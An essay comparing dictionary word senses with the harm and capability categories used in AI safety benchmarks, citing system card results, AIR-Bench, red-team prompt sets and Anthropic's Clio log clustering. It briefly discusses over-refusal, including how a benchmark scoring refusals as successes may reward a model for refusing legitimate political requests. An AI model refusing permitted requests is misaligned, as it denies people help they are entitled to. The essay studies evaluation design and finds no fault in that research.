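# Are the Categories in AI Safety Evaluations Relative to a Purpose? Word Senses, Harm Taxonomies and How to Build Them from Examples

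## Background: word senses, harm categories and capability categories

Developers, governments and researchers run AI safety evaluations to find out whether an AI model gives people harmful help or has abilities that someone could use to do serious damage. Besides an overall score, evaluators usually report results by category, such as fraud, self-harm or biological weapons. Someone has to choose those categories and decide where each one ends. Lexicographers have long made similar decisions about the meanings of words, and some have come to believe that a word has no fixed set of meanings until somebody sorts its uses for a purpose. One can ask whether the categories in a safety evaluation depend on a purpose in the same way.

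### Word senses and citations

A word sense is one of the meanings that a dictionary lists for a word. The full list is the word's sense inventory, from which a human labeller or a program must choose when the word appears in a text. Modern lexicographers draw up the list from citations, which are recorded uses of a word in context. Citations now usually come from a corpus, a large body of text that a computer can search.

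In *I don't believe in word senses*, first published in 1997, Adam Kilgarriff (2008) divides the work of defining a word's senses into four steps. The lexicographer first calls up citations for the word. She then sorts them into clusters whose members have much in common with each other and little with members of other clusters. Third, she works out what holds each cluster together, moving citations where necessary. Finally, she writes definitions based on the result. In a later chapter, *Word Senses*, Kilgarriff calls the third step a "fallible post hoc attempt" to spell out criteria that the lexicographer probably did not have consciously in mind while clustering.

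These steps work well for the noun "bank". "A bank loan" and "a granny who tried to rob a bank" go in one pile, and "the grassy river bank" goes in another. Hanks (2000), in *Do Word Meanings Exist?*, took a random sample of 1,000 occurrences of the word from the British National Corpus and found none in which the financial and riverside readings were equally plausible. He adds that the example is easier than it looks, because these are two words with different origins that share a spelling.

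The verb "check" is harder. Its two main senses are to inspect something, as when a clerk checks figures, and to make something stop or slow down, as when guerrillas check an army's advance. But Hanks found a sentence about two European bodies that were mainly advisory, "with very little checking power". Here "checking" apparently has both senses, and reading more of the text does not help to choose between them. A lexicographer can file the citation under either sense, under both, or under a new one.

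Lexicographers use "lumping" for treating two slightly different patterns of use as a single sense, and "splitting" for treating them as separate senses. Some competent lexicographers lump where others split the same word. Kilgarriff notes that the COBUILD dictionary gives "knife" one sense for the weapon and another for the cutlery, while the Longman learners' dictionary covers both with a single sense, roughly an object with a blade.

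### Safety benchmarks and harm categories

A benchmark is a standard set of test cases with a scoring rule, used to compare models on the same test. Each test case, such as a prompt or a question, is called an item. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and describes them as normative, whereas ordinary benchmarks are descriptive. GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 on an ordinary benchmark because it knows more and writes more coherently, but it may score worse on a safety benchmark because it can help design a weapon and GPT-2 can't. The scoring rule of a safety benchmark therefore has to include some view of what counts as harm.

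*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five existing benchmarks and sorts the risks into six categories: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. One item asks how to make a bomb, and the safe response is to refuse. Another asks how to "kill a docker process", which means shutting down a piece of software, so refusing is an error. For every benchmark except a multiple-choice one, two language models score each answer for harmlessness. *HELM Safety* averages the two scores, then averages across the benchmarks to give each model a single score between 0 and 1.

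An item in such a test can have a category label, and the model's answer gets its own label, such as safe or unsafe. In 79% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, the main or only metric is a pass-or-fail rate. The labels come from people or from models, including guard models, which developers build to mark prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe. When several labellers work independently, researchers measure their agreement, or how often they give the same item the same label, and sometimes correct for matches expected by chance.

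A harm category is a class of requests or outputs grouped by the harm they could cause. A benchmark's whole set of categories, often arranged in levels, is its taxonomy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives a recent taxonomy in use. Anthropic tested the model with prompts in seven languages across 16 "policy areas". The name reflects where the categories come from. A policy is the set of written rules that say what a given operator counts as a violation, and Anthropic's evaluators start largely from the company's own. The main score is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts to which the model's reply did not facilitate the harm. Evaluators also count refusals of harmless requests, so that a model cannot do well by refusing everything. Some results for the model on its own, without the standing instructions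 that Anthropic adds in its consumer product, look like this:

| Category | Harmless replies to single harmful or risky requests | Refusals of benign requests | Appropriate conduct through a long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 policy areas | 94.67% | 0% | no overall figure |
| Child safety | 99.90% | 0% | 84% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 0% | 60% |

The figures in the last column can't be compared across categories, because graders apply a different rubric in each risk area. In the first column, the overall figure is lower than both figures beneath it. It is also almost two points lower than the figure for Anthropic's preceding model. Anthropic attributes most of that drop to illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence.

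Harm taxonomies also differ in which categories they lump together and which they split. Anthropic scores disordered eating separately from suicide and self-harm. *HarmProfile* (2026), a collection of harmful material produced by leading models, makes suicide, self-injury and eating disorders subcategories of "Self-Harm". A model that handled suicide well and starvation diets badly would get two quite different scores under the first scheme, but one middling score at the top level of the second. Such gaps occur in practice. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that perceive a scene from their user's point of view, Gemini-3-flash's rate of unsafe responses was 28.2 percentage points below its overall rate for physical-harm queries and 17.2 points above it for psychological-harm queries.

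Policies can also set different limits for different people. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company applies stricter thresholds to users it believes to be under 18, and tests those thresholds in six categories that include emotional reliance, gore and access to age-restricted goods. A reply that is allowed for an adult may therefore be a violation when the user is fifteen.

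### Capability categories

Harm categories sort what people ask for and what models produce. Capability categories group the things a model may be able to do by the danger they could create, whether or not the model would agree to do them. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which means that with suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security flaws and develop new attacks that use them, against a wide range of well-defended targets and without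 human direction. Such levels are part of frontier safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities.

The same subject can appear in both harm categories and capability categories. Anthropic tests whether its model cooperates with a simulated user seeking a biological weapon, and separately tests how much the model could contribute to making one. One result can change without the other. The instructions Anthropic adds in its consumer product raise the harmless response rate in the table from 94.67% to 99.53%, but they don't change the underlying model or whatever it has learned about chemistry.

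Evaluators therefore need to say which attribute they want to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), distinguishes tests of capability from tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) and from attempts to break a model's safeguards. It also recommends that evaluators define the construct, the attribute a test score is supposed to measure, precisely and in advance. For example, a high refusal rate is poor evidence about whether a model could help make a known weapon.

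### Task, purpose and three possible answers

A task is the operation a system is to perform, such as deciding which requests to refuse. A purpose is what the evaluator wants the result for, such as deciding on a release, comparing models, or finding and repairing faults. Writers on word senses often conflate the two. Kilgarriff writes in the abstract of his best-known paper both that citations fall into senses "according to the purposes" of whoever clusters them and that senses exist "only relative to a task". *What is word sense disambiguation good for?* (Kilgarriff, 1997), a companion paper, uses the phrase "a particular human purpose".

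The drop in Anthropic's illegal-substances score illustrates how evaluators doing the same task for different purposes could grade a reply differently. In one test, the model declined to name the injection dose a user had asked for, but then gave specific details on making an injection safer. Many replies of this type actively discouraged drug use, but Anthropic still flagged them for their procedural detail. It explains that its grading is "deliberately conservative" so that it can see more of the ways a model might fail. An evaluator at a drug-treatment service might instead want to know whether the model is fit to answer the service's clients. This evaluator would also sort replies about drugs into harmful and harmless, but could reasonably pass the reply that Anthropic failed, because the service itself gives advice on safer injection.

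When evaluators draw a boundary between two categories or around a single one, what makes it the right boundary?

One possible answer is that harms and abilities come in kinds that existed in the world before anyone wrote a test. If so, an evaluator who treats two of these kinds as one has made a mistake, whatever the test is for, and teams working separately should arrive at much the same categories. Those categories might also match latent factors, which are dimensions along which models differ and which researchers estimate from test results because they can't observe them directly.

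Alternatively, the task may determine where the boundary falls. In that case, a filter that blocks requests and a program that directs distressed users to a helpline may well need different categories, but two evaluators of the same filter should arrive at the same ones. If they don't, at least one of them has misunderstood what the filter is for.

If the evaluator's purpose determines where a category's boundary lies, two evaluators of the same filter can draw different lines without either being wrong, even if they share a task. Some choices are still mistakes. Someone who wants to repair a model but puts all its failures into one category has chosen badly by her own standard.

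The drug example is compatible with all three views. Someone who thinks the world fixes the boundary can reply that the advice on injection is equally harmful in both offices, and that Anthropic has only decided to accept more false alarms. The International Network describes a similar choice in hiring software, which an employer may tune to miss few strong candidates or to let few weak ones through. The employer's aims determine the tuning but not who is a strong candidate. Someone who thinks the task fixes the boundary can say that the two evaluators had different tasks, since one was looking for procedural detail and the other for harm on balance. How finely a task is described matters a good deal, since a detailed enough description may fix the boundary without reference to purpose. The answer may also differ between categories, for example between child sexual abuse and "emotional reliance."

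### Where the comparison with dictionaries may fail

A harm taxonomy is analogous to a dictionary. A recorded prompt or output corresponds to a citation, a category to a sense, and the taxonomy to a sense inventory. The two also differ in obvious ways, and the analogy still has to prove useful.

Unlike word senses, harm categories concern events that have victims. A lexicographer who files a citation of "knife" under the wrong sense injures no one, but if a model helps a man track down the wife who left him, she is in danger under any taxonomy, including one with no category for it. Her danger does not depend on the evaluator's purpose, which is some evidence that harm categories reflect the world rather than that purpose. However, the fact that someone was harmed does not obviously settle whether suicide and eating disorders are one category or two.

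Lexicographers describe how people use words, whereas policy writers set rules. A lexicographer who leaves out a common use of a word has described English wrongly, but a company that bans romantic roleplay with teenagers has not misreported anything, because the ban is what makes the roleplay a violation. In this respect, harm categories are more a matter of choice than word senses are, though the difference is one of degree. People use dictionaries to settle arguments, and Kilgarriff describes how that demand pushes lexicographers to present clearly separate senses whether or not a word has them. Policy writers, meanwhile, can get facts wrong, for example by banning a kind of advice in the mistaken belief that it leads to injuries.

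Capability categories also differ from word senses because they concern performance that an evaluator can measure. For example, an evaluator can let a model try to find an unknown security flaw without help. But the result does not determine how many flaws the model must find, or how well protected the system must be, for the capability to count as "Critical".

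## The argument that word senses exist only relative to a purpose

The lexicographer Sue Atkins told a workshop in 1994 that she did not believe in word senses. She was responding to colleagues who assumed that a word's senses do not overlap. Kilgarriff used her remark as the title of a 1997 paper and built an argument around it. He was writing mainly for researchers in word sense disambiguation, who design programs to identify which sense of a word applies in a given text. Most of them took their list of senses from a dictionary, assuming that it described the senses English has.

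The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who says that word senses exist needs a way to tell whether two uses of a word belong to the same sense.
2. Linguists' tests and psychologists' experiments do not provide one for the words people disagree about.
3. Lexicographers do provide one. They sort citations into clusters, and two uses share a sense if they fall in the same cluster.
4. How a lexicographer clusters depends on what she is clustering for.

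Take away the purposes, Kilgarriff concludes, and there are citations but no word senses.

### Tests for ambiguity

Some differences in meaning are plainly not differences in sense. When someone oils a bike we think of its moving parts, and when someone dries one we think of the frame and saddle, but nobody concludes that "bike" has two senses. Linguists have devised several tests to separate cases like this from real ambiguity. Kilgarriff focuses on one of the better ones, the crossed-readings test, which uses a sentence where "so did" replaces a repeated phrase. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" can mean that both women brought a fish or that both brought a long-handled medieval weapon, but not that one brought a fish and the other a weapon, so "pike" is ambiguous. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" is fine if Tom raised his left hand and Dick his right, so "hand" has a single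 sense that covers both.

Those two words were clear without a test, so Kilgarriff looked for harder ones. He compared four dictionaries for learners of English and picked out words that one team of lexicographers had split into separate senses and another had combined. One was "bean", since people plant rows of beans and also cook them. To apply the test, a reader must decide whether "Ellen bought some beans, and so did Harry" could mean that Ellen bought plants and Harry bought food. A reader who is unsure whether "bean" has two senses will probably be unsure about this too. Some beans also fall between the two readings, such as those that Harry buys at a supermarket and means to plant. Kilgarriff therefore requires both readings to be typical ones, but he admits that this requirement is hard to make precise.

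"Disappear" raises a different problem, because the test's result may have nothing to do with how many senses the word has. John has disappeared if he was here a moment ago and has left, and my keys have disappeared if I can't find them. In "Martha disappeared and so did Maud", the verb can't have one reading for Martha and the other for Maud, which suggests two senses. But the first reading describes an event and the second a state, and joining the two tends to sound odd in English whatever the words mean. "I evicted and knew her" is odd in the same way, although nobody would attribute that to an ambiguous word.

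Even when a sentence is clearly odd, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a word with two senses. "The newspaper costs 25p and sacked all its staff" sounds wrong, and the reason could be that "newspaper" has one sense for the copy and another for the company. But explaining oddities this way would require more and more senses, one for each kind of thing a speaker might use the word to refer to. Kilgarriff thinks the oddity arises after the hearer has looked up the word, while working out what the speaker is talking about. He sees no way to observe where the lookup ends and this more general interpretation begins.

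His claim that the tests give unstable results is weaker. He mentions preliminary work suggesting that informants often disagree, and a critic who got different tests to contradict each other, but he also complains that nobody had studied the matter carefully. So as of 1997 the tests were unproven for the hard cases, but he had not shown that no test could work.

### Evidence from reaction times

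If the mind stores some senses separately, experiments might reveal which. People who have just heard "doctor" are quicker to recognise "nurse" as a word, an effect called priming. After hearing "bank" on its own, they are quicker to recognise both "river" and "money". When the context suits only one of these, they stop being quicker to recognise the other within about a fifth of a second. Perhaps any word that produces this pattern is ambiguous.

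Kilgarriff describes an experiment by Williams, published in 1992, that tested the idea on adjectives such as "firm", which can mean solid or strict. People were still quicker with "solid" when the context called for "strict", but they were no quicker with "strict" when it called for "solid". The two meanings are apparently neither independent nor identical. Williams also warned that results varied considerably between words and between people, so a lexicographer could hardly use the method to decide how many senses to list.

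Later experiments gave more support to word senses. In *Making Sense About Sense*, the computational linguists Ide and Wilks cite work by Klein and Murphy, who showed people a word in one context and then in another. Some of the words were homographs, which are unrelated words that share a spelling. Others had senses with a common history, such as "paper" in "daily paper" and "wrapping paper". Reaction times did not distinguish the two groups, and Ide and Wilks infer that some related senses are as distinct in people's minds as homographs are. This counts against Kilgarriff, because the people in the experiments were not separating senses in order to write a dictionary. But Klein and Murphy wanted to show that the mind stores some related senses separately, and did not try to establish which ones, so their results don't show where the boundaries of "bean" lie.

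### Sorting citations

Kilgarriff bases his own criterion on how lexicographers cluster a word's uses before they write definitions. Two uses belong to the same sense in a given dictionary if and only if the lexicographer would have put them in the same cluster. This criterion does give an answer for "bean", which has two senses in some dictionaries and one in others. Kilgarriff adds that when a lexicographer lumps uses together or splits them, the opposite decision would often have been just as valid.

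The criterion defines only what counts as a sense in a particular dictionary. To conclude that there are no other senses, one has to assume that nobody will find a better criterion. For centuries people had poor tests for telling gold from other metals, but whether a metal was gold did not depend on their purposes.

The account also needs a notion of similarity. Kilgarriff grants that "clustering" is a metaphor, which treats citations as points in a space with measurable distances between them. He classifies how uses of a word can be related but offers no measure of distance, and his earlier work suggests why one would be hard to find. In his doctoral thesis, *Polysemy*, Kilgarriff (1992) tried to classify the 187 distinctions between numbered senses on twelve pages of the Longman learners' dictionary. Four common types accounted for only 79 of them. He concluded that lexicographers split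 words into senses on very varied grounds and rely in the end on trained intuition.

### What "handbag" shows

Kilgarriff used "handbag", a word that appears to have just one sense, to show what happens at the edges of a sense. The British National Corpus contains 715 citations of the word and its related forms, three of them verbs. About 97% fit the Longman definition, a small bag in which women carry money and personal things, as when people lose, search or admire handbags.

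The other couple of dozen vary. One woman moves "from handbags", a department of a store, to the flower shop. Bats hang in trees like handbags. Margaret Thatcher figuratively hits institutions with hers, and various old ladies use theirs as weapons. A football manager plays down a scuffle between players as "handbags at 10 paces". Groups of women at discos dance round their handbags, and clubbers took "handbag" from that phrase as the name of a kind of music.

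Kilgarriff thinks a dictionary should give any of these uses its own entry if it is common enough and readers could not easily work it out from what they already know. In his later chapter on word senses, he uses examples from food to show that the easier a use is to guess, the more common it must be to be listed. Anyone can guess that "warthog" might mean the animal's meat, so dictionaries leave that out. The meat sense of "turkey" is just as easy to guess, but it is so common that they include it. "Tangerine" as a colour is harder to guess, so dictionaries list it at a lower frequency. Homographs are impossible to guess, so they need only be about as common as other rare words in the dictionary.

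The weapon use could reasonably count as a sense under this rule. A briefcase would do as much damage, but "briefcases at ten paces" does not mean the same as "handbags at ten paces", so the reader has to know something about the word "handbag" in particular. Dictionaries omit the use because it is rare, and perhaps also because a handbag used as a weapon still fits the ordinary definition. The musical use is rarer still and was already out of date by 1996. But it would be prominent in a corpus of music journalism from the time, and Kilgarriff says that a dictionary of 1990s music journalism would include it.

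A lexicographer's purpose thus affects which texts she searches, how common a use must be before she lists it, and how much she leaves her readers to work out. But these are all decisions about what to list. British speakers in the 1990s associated handbags with a comic sort of violence whether or not any dictionary mentioned it. Kilgarriff comes close to granting this in his later chapter, where he calls a meaning "lexicalized" for a speaker if her long-term memory holds specific knowledge about it, beyond what she could infer from other meanings and the context. Dictionary senses are then a subset of the meanings that many speakers have already lexicalized before a lexicographer selects from them according to her purpose.

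### Why almost everyone splits "pike"

Kilgarriff treats homographs like "pike" as a limiting case of the claim that word senses depend on a purpose. Almost anyone with a reason to attend to a sentence about a pike also has a reason to care whether it is a fish or a weapon, so nearly every useful sense inventory will split the word. One exception is a program that reads text aloud, which can ignore the difference because the two words sound the same.

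One could reverse this explanation and say that so many purposes require the split because fish and weapons are so different. Kilgarriff's thesis gives this some support. One of his four types of distinction covers words like "marrow", which can be the substance in bones or a vegetable. He says the dictionary definition in these cases points to classes that non-linguistic facts already separate. The type also includes social classes, such as the army officers and the race officials who are both called marshals. Only eleven of the 187 distinctions were of this type, so if non-linguistic facts determine some of the boundaries in a dictionary, they do not determine most of them. The history of words does not determine the boundaries either. "Port" the drink and "port" the harbour both go back to the Latin *portus*, whereas "ear" for hearing and "ear" of corn have separate origins but strike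 many speakers as related.

Harm taxonomies probably contain a few boundaries as robust as the one in "pike". Malware and child sexual abuse differ in their victims, the expertise needed to recognise them and the laws that apply, so an evaluator who wants any categories beyond "safe" and "unsafe" is unlikely to put them together. The boundary between suicide and eating disorders looks more like the one in "bean", since Anthropic scores the two separately and *HarmProfile* puts them under one heading.

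### Task or purpose

Kilgarriff makes senses relative to a "task" in some places, to "purposes" in others and, in his conclusion, to "a set of interests". In *Adam Kilgarriff's Legacy to Computational Linguistics and Beyond*, written after his death, his collaborators Evans, Gelbukh and others take the wording about tasks as his actual view, but they admit that they disagree about whether he believed in word senses at all.

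The claim about tasks has good support in the companion paper, where Kilgarriff compares what different programs need. English speakers do not think of "blue" as ambiguous, but Russian has one word for light blue and another for dark, so a program that translates into Russian has to split it into two senses. The translation system SYSTRAN had 400 rules for deciding whether to translate "oil" into French as *huile* or *pétrole*. A program that searches for documents needs far fewer distinctions. In one experiment on a small specialist collection, researchers removed the ambiguity by hand, and the search results improved by only 2%.

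These examples do not show that purposes matter once the task is fixed. Suppose that two companies both use machine translation from English into Russian, one to publish a paint catalogue and the other to show its engineers roughly what a report is about. The catalogue needs the right Russian word for light or dark blue, while the engineers would lose very little if one word were used for both. The companies share a task but have reason to use different sense inventories, so the claim about purposes is stronger than the claim about tasks. A finer description would make these two tasks, but only by including what each company wants the translation for.

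Even a purpose may not settle where one word sense ends and another begins. The COBUILD and Longman dictionaries both explain English to learners, yet one splits "knife" into senses that the other lumps together. Kilgarriff says the opposite decision would often have been just as valid. If so, two teams with the same task and purpose can draw different boundaries and both be right. Counting each publisher's taste for lumping or splitting as part of its purpose would not explain the decision, because we can learn that taste only from how the publisher has lumped and split.

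### Hanks and meaning potential

After more than thirty years of writing and editing dictionary definitions, Hanks asked whether word meanings exist and answered "Yes, but". In his view, a meaning is an event that happens when one person uses a word and another understands it. Outside such events, a word has only a meaning potential, a set of components that speakers can draw on in different combinations.

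For the financial "bank", he lists an institution, a large building, storage, safekeeping, money, transactions and a staff of people, but no component is necessary. A blood bank involves storage and safekeeping but no money. An assault "in a bank doorway" involves the building, and when a bank defends the terms of an agreement, "bank" refers to the people who run it. The components of the other "bank" aren't necessary either. It is typically sloping land beside water, but there are also banks of snow and grassy banks beside roads. A component can also be present without mattering. If Adam is sitting on a bank among the bulrushes, its slope doesn't matter until he slides into the river.

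Hanks agrees with Kilgarriff that there is no single correct number of senses. Whether "river bank" and "sand bank" are one sense or two depends on what the user wants the list for, or is a matter of taste. But Hanks thinks a lexicographer can read even a modest number of citations and estimate how often each component of a word's meaning is active and how the components usually combine, and so arrive at a default reading of the word. These estimates don't depend on the user's purpose or taste, so a lexicographer who groups uses into a few broad senses and one who splits them into many could both work from them.

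The proposal still requires choices, since somebody has to decide that storage and safekeeping are two components instead of one. Hanks also concedes that it is not always clear which components a context activates. But the proposal separates recording what is in a citation from deciding how to classify it. An evaluator could likewise record that a model's reply about drugs names a substance, omits the dose, describes how to inject and urges the user to stop, and decide later which category the reply belongs in.

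### Wilks's objections

In *Senses and Texts*, Wilks (1998) called Kilgarriff's negative claims "simply wrong". His main target was Kilgarriff's *Dictionary word sense distinctions* (1992), in which Kilgarriff tried to match the uses of words in a corpus with the senses in a dictionary. Of the words with more than one sense, 87% had at least one use that did not fit exactly one of the listed senses. Wilks pointed out that this figure counts words rather than uses, so it is compatible with 99% of uses fitting perfectly well. Many readers had taken it to mean that dictionary senses fail to cover most of what people write.

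Simple arithmetic supports his point. Suppose that each use of a word has the same small chance *p* of being a problem, independently of the others, and that the word occurs *n* times. The chance of at least one problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About 87% of words will have at least one problem if 1% of uses are problems and each word occurs 200 times, but also if 20% of uses are problems and each word occurs nine times. The percentage of words with a problem is therefore, by itself, almost no evidence of how well the senses fit.

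Wilks's evidence is closer to the second case. He cites an informal analysis in which about 20% of uses did not fit a unique dictionary sense, and a program whose choices matched hand-assigned labels for 75% to 80% of uses, far below 99%. Results can be much better when lexicographers write the senses carefully from corpus evidence. Evans and colleagues report that in Senseval, an evaluation exercise that Kilgarriff helped to organise, separate teams gave matching labels 95.5% of the time for four words. But this consistency does not refute the 1997 argument, because people can apply a list consistently even if somebody with another purpose would have written a different one.

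Wilks also held that dictionaries differ, but not "arbitrarily much". If senses were wholly up to the lexicographer, we would expect more variety. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks all clusterings are equally good, but it is weaker against Kilgarriff, who expects similar purposes to produce similar lists. Publishers sell to similar buyers, in a format that has changed little since Samuel Johnson's day. Agreement between dictionaries would be better evidence of real boundaries if their makers had different purposes. Similar categories in two safety benchmarks may likewise reflect similar purposes rather than real boundaries.

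His remaining objections concern Kilgarriff's proposal to base senses on clusters of citations. When a program does the clustering, quirks of the corpus produce some "monsters" that a person has to weed out. How general the clusters are depends on the programmer's settings. The clusters have no names, so it is unclear what one could ask a human labeller to do to check them. Finally, any new citation will be closest to some cluster, so a program can always assign it to one, and doing so is no evidence that the clusters are senses.

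These are good reasons not to treat a program's output as a sense inventory, but they are weaker objections to Kilgarriff's account of lexicographers, who work out what a cluster has in common and then write a definition that others can apply. The dependence on settings even supports his argument, since somebody has to choose the settings and will need a reason. Wilks runs into the same difficulty in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation just one more NLP task?*, where he argues that for anyone who keeps a list of senses, vagueness comes down to setting a threshold. The threshold determines how well a use must fit a sense before a program assigns it to that sense, and when the program should add a new one. He would tune it to see "what works and fits our intuitions", but what works for a document search may not work for a translator.

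### Broad senses

Perhaps only fine distinctions between senses cause trouble. Ide and Wilks propose that language-processing programs should stick to broad senses, about as far apart as homographs. WordNet, a lexical database that researchers often use as a sense inventory, lists seven senses of "paper", including the newspaper one reads, the firm that publishes it, and the newspaper as a physical object. Ide and Wilks suggest reducing the seven to three: the material, a composition or article, and a newspaper in all its aspects. French has a different word for each (*papier*, *article* and *journal*). Programs can make distinctions of this size with about 95% accuracy, and Klein and Murphy's experiments suggest that people's minds make some of them too.

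If several largely unrelated methods produce the same boundaries between word senses, those boundaries probably do not come from one lexicographer's aims. In one series of studies, researchers clustered the uses of English words by how translators had rendered them in seven other languages. These clusters agreed with clusters made by four people 74% of the time, while the people agreed with each other 79% of the time.

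But the methods do not always agree. English "wing" and Italian *ala* have both spread from birds to aeroplanes, buildings and football positions, so comparing the two languages would show one sense where there are arguably several. Estonian and Romanian have a special word for the back of the head, which English speakers normally just call the head. Ide and Wilks accept that someone must decide how many languages must make a distinction before it counts. They offer their three senses of "paper" as an illustration and do not claim to have established them scientifically.

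Their reason for preferring broad senses is also practical. They argue that lexicographers draw fine distinctions to explain words to people who don't know them, and that most programs don't need distinctions made for that purpose. This is consistent with Kilgarriff's view. Wilks had earlier admitted that a retreat to broad senses could look like "changing the data to suit what you can accomplish". An evaluator who merges two harm categories because labellers keep confusing them is open to the same suspicion, unless nobody needed the distinction.

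### Which parts of the argument survive

Nobody in this dispute defends a single correct list of senses. In 1972, long before Kilgarriff's paper, Wilks observed that "stake" has the same sense in having a stake in a country and placing a stake on a horse race if the dictionary has one entry for any kind of investment, but different senses if it has a separate entry for bets. Disambiguation, he wrote, "can have no absolute quality about it". Ide and Wilks note that Oxford University Press publishes its main English dictionary in at least four sizes, and that a shorter dictionary doesn't always select its senses from a longer one, because the lexicographers may have divided up the word differently. Kilgarriff is therefore right that a sense inventory made for one use may be wrong for another, and that anyone who borrows one should check that it suits their use.

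Kilgarriff's claim that words have no senses without a purpose is much less secure. It depends on there being no other criterion for distinguishing senses, and he showed only that the criteria available in 1997 did not settle the hard cases. Speakers remember particular uses of words, some meanings correspond to things that differ independently of language, and translators and experimental subjects pick out some of the same broad distinctions as lexicographers. These uses would differ even without a purpose, though a purpose can make the difference irrelevant. His claim is more plausible for words like "bean" and "knife", whose uses differ in several small ways, so that somebody has to decide which differences matter.

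The argument doesn't settle the question for harm categories in general either, since some may be like "pike" and others like "knife". An evaluator who believes a boundary is more than her own choice can look for people with other aims and methods who draw it in the same place. If she finds none, she can still defend the boundary by explaining what she needs it for.

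## Collecting the examples

Where evaluators look for examples affects which categories they end up with. A lexicographer is more likely to notice the musical sense of "handbag" in music journalism. Similarly, an evaluator who reads Chinese regulations will find a category for subverting state authority, while one who reads complaints on Reddit will find grief over the loss of an AI companion, and each will probably miss the other's category.

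### Laws and company policies

*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) is a benchmark of 5,694 prompts in 314 categories, which researchers derived from eight government policies and 16 company policies. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) explains the method. The researchers read documents from the European Union, the United States, China and nine AI developers line by line, listed every risk they found, and reworded similar entries to match. For example, OpenAI banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a professional, and Google banned the unlicensed practice of the same professions, so the researchers recorded the three fields as shared categories. Google's policy also mentioned accounting and government services, which became two more categories. The researchers then grouped the 314 categories into 45 broader ones, then into 16, and finally into four.

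They call this method "bottom-up" because they started from the wording of the policies rather than a theory of risk. But they collected rules, so the taxonomy is top-down in a more important sense. It records what governments and companies have decided to forbid or regulate. It can't contain a harm that none of them has thought of, and it doesn't show how often people do the forbidden things.

The number of categories on a subject also depends on how the researchers combined the rules. They produced 72 categories by pairing kinds of privacy violation with types of sensitive data, and another 60 by pairing kinds of discrimination with protected characteristics such as age or caste. An average over all 314 categories would give these two subjects 42% of the weight, regardless of their share of the harm.

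Some categories depend on very few documents. Among the company policies, only Stability AI's specifically covers non-consensual nudity, perhaps because the company makes image generators. A 2023 White House order covers disempowering workers, but no company's policy does. Only Chinese regulations and the policies of two Chinese companies cover disrupting social order, and the researchers say some of what Chinese regulators demand amounts to censorship. A benchmark that counts refusals as successes in this category may reward a model for refusing legitimate political requests.

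### Prompts written for a test

Many benchmarks use prompts written by red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a list of harm taxonomies from the research institute Ai2, includes a set of 20 tags for red-teamers' attacks on Anthropic's models. The tags range from fraud to animal abuse, with an "Other" tag for attacks that fit none of the named harms. Collections of red-teamers' prompts omit attacks that no red-teamer tried, and they over-represent harms that are easy to think of and to request in a short exchange.

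Language models can write prompts much faster than people. According to Yu and colleagues, models generated most of the prompts in AIR-Bench and people then reviewed them. Because the prompts were written to fit existing categories, they are poor evidence that the categories are well drawn. A lexicographer would have the same problem if she checked a definition against sentences she had made up to illustrate it. Model-written tests can be more informative when researchers use them to explore. Yu and colleagues cite work by Perez and others, who discovered new kinds of failure this way.

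### Records of real use

Companies that run chatbots have logs of what people ask. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic sorts its logs without staff having to read the raw conversations. A language model first summarises what each user wanted, leaving out private details. Software then turns each summary into a point, placing similar requests close together, and divides the points into clusters. A model gives each cluster a title, and the system arranges the clusters in levels, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones. In a sample of one million conversations, the largest broad category was web and mobile app development, with over 10% of the total.

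Clio can reveal abuse that nobody was looking for. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, which the rules prohibit. A benchmark made of separate prompts can't represent this harm, because the violation is in the pattern across accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues also tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations that they had generated from a list of categories. Clio matched the conversations to the correct broad categories with 94% accuracy. The test shows that Clio can recover categories built into the data, but it doesn't show whether real conversations divide so neatly.

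Logs over-represent whatever is popular with a product's users. WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, contains many requests for image-generation prompts, while LMSYS, another public collection, has more attempts to test what models can do. Anthropic left business customers out of its published Clio results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* described how outside teams used Clio's successor, Anthropic Insights, to study roughly 250,000 conversations each from April and May 2026. Anthropic again excluded business customers, along with everyone who connects their own software to its models, so a fraud operation that works through such software would not appear in the sample.

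Rare requests are even harder to find. Clio normally discards small clusters to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how such systems can leak private information, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of "small". Anthropic removes this limit when it searches for abuse. Even then, Clio works by finding patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

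### Incident reports and complaints

A log records what someone asked a model but seldom what happened next, whereas incident reports start from the harm. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes two large collections of incidents. An OECD monitor uses language models to catalogue over 17,000 incidents and hazards from the news, and the AI Incident Database holds over 1,600 reports submitted by contributors. Researchers can build categories directly from such records. One taxonomy in Ai2's list sorts 321 privacy incidents into 12 kinds of risk.

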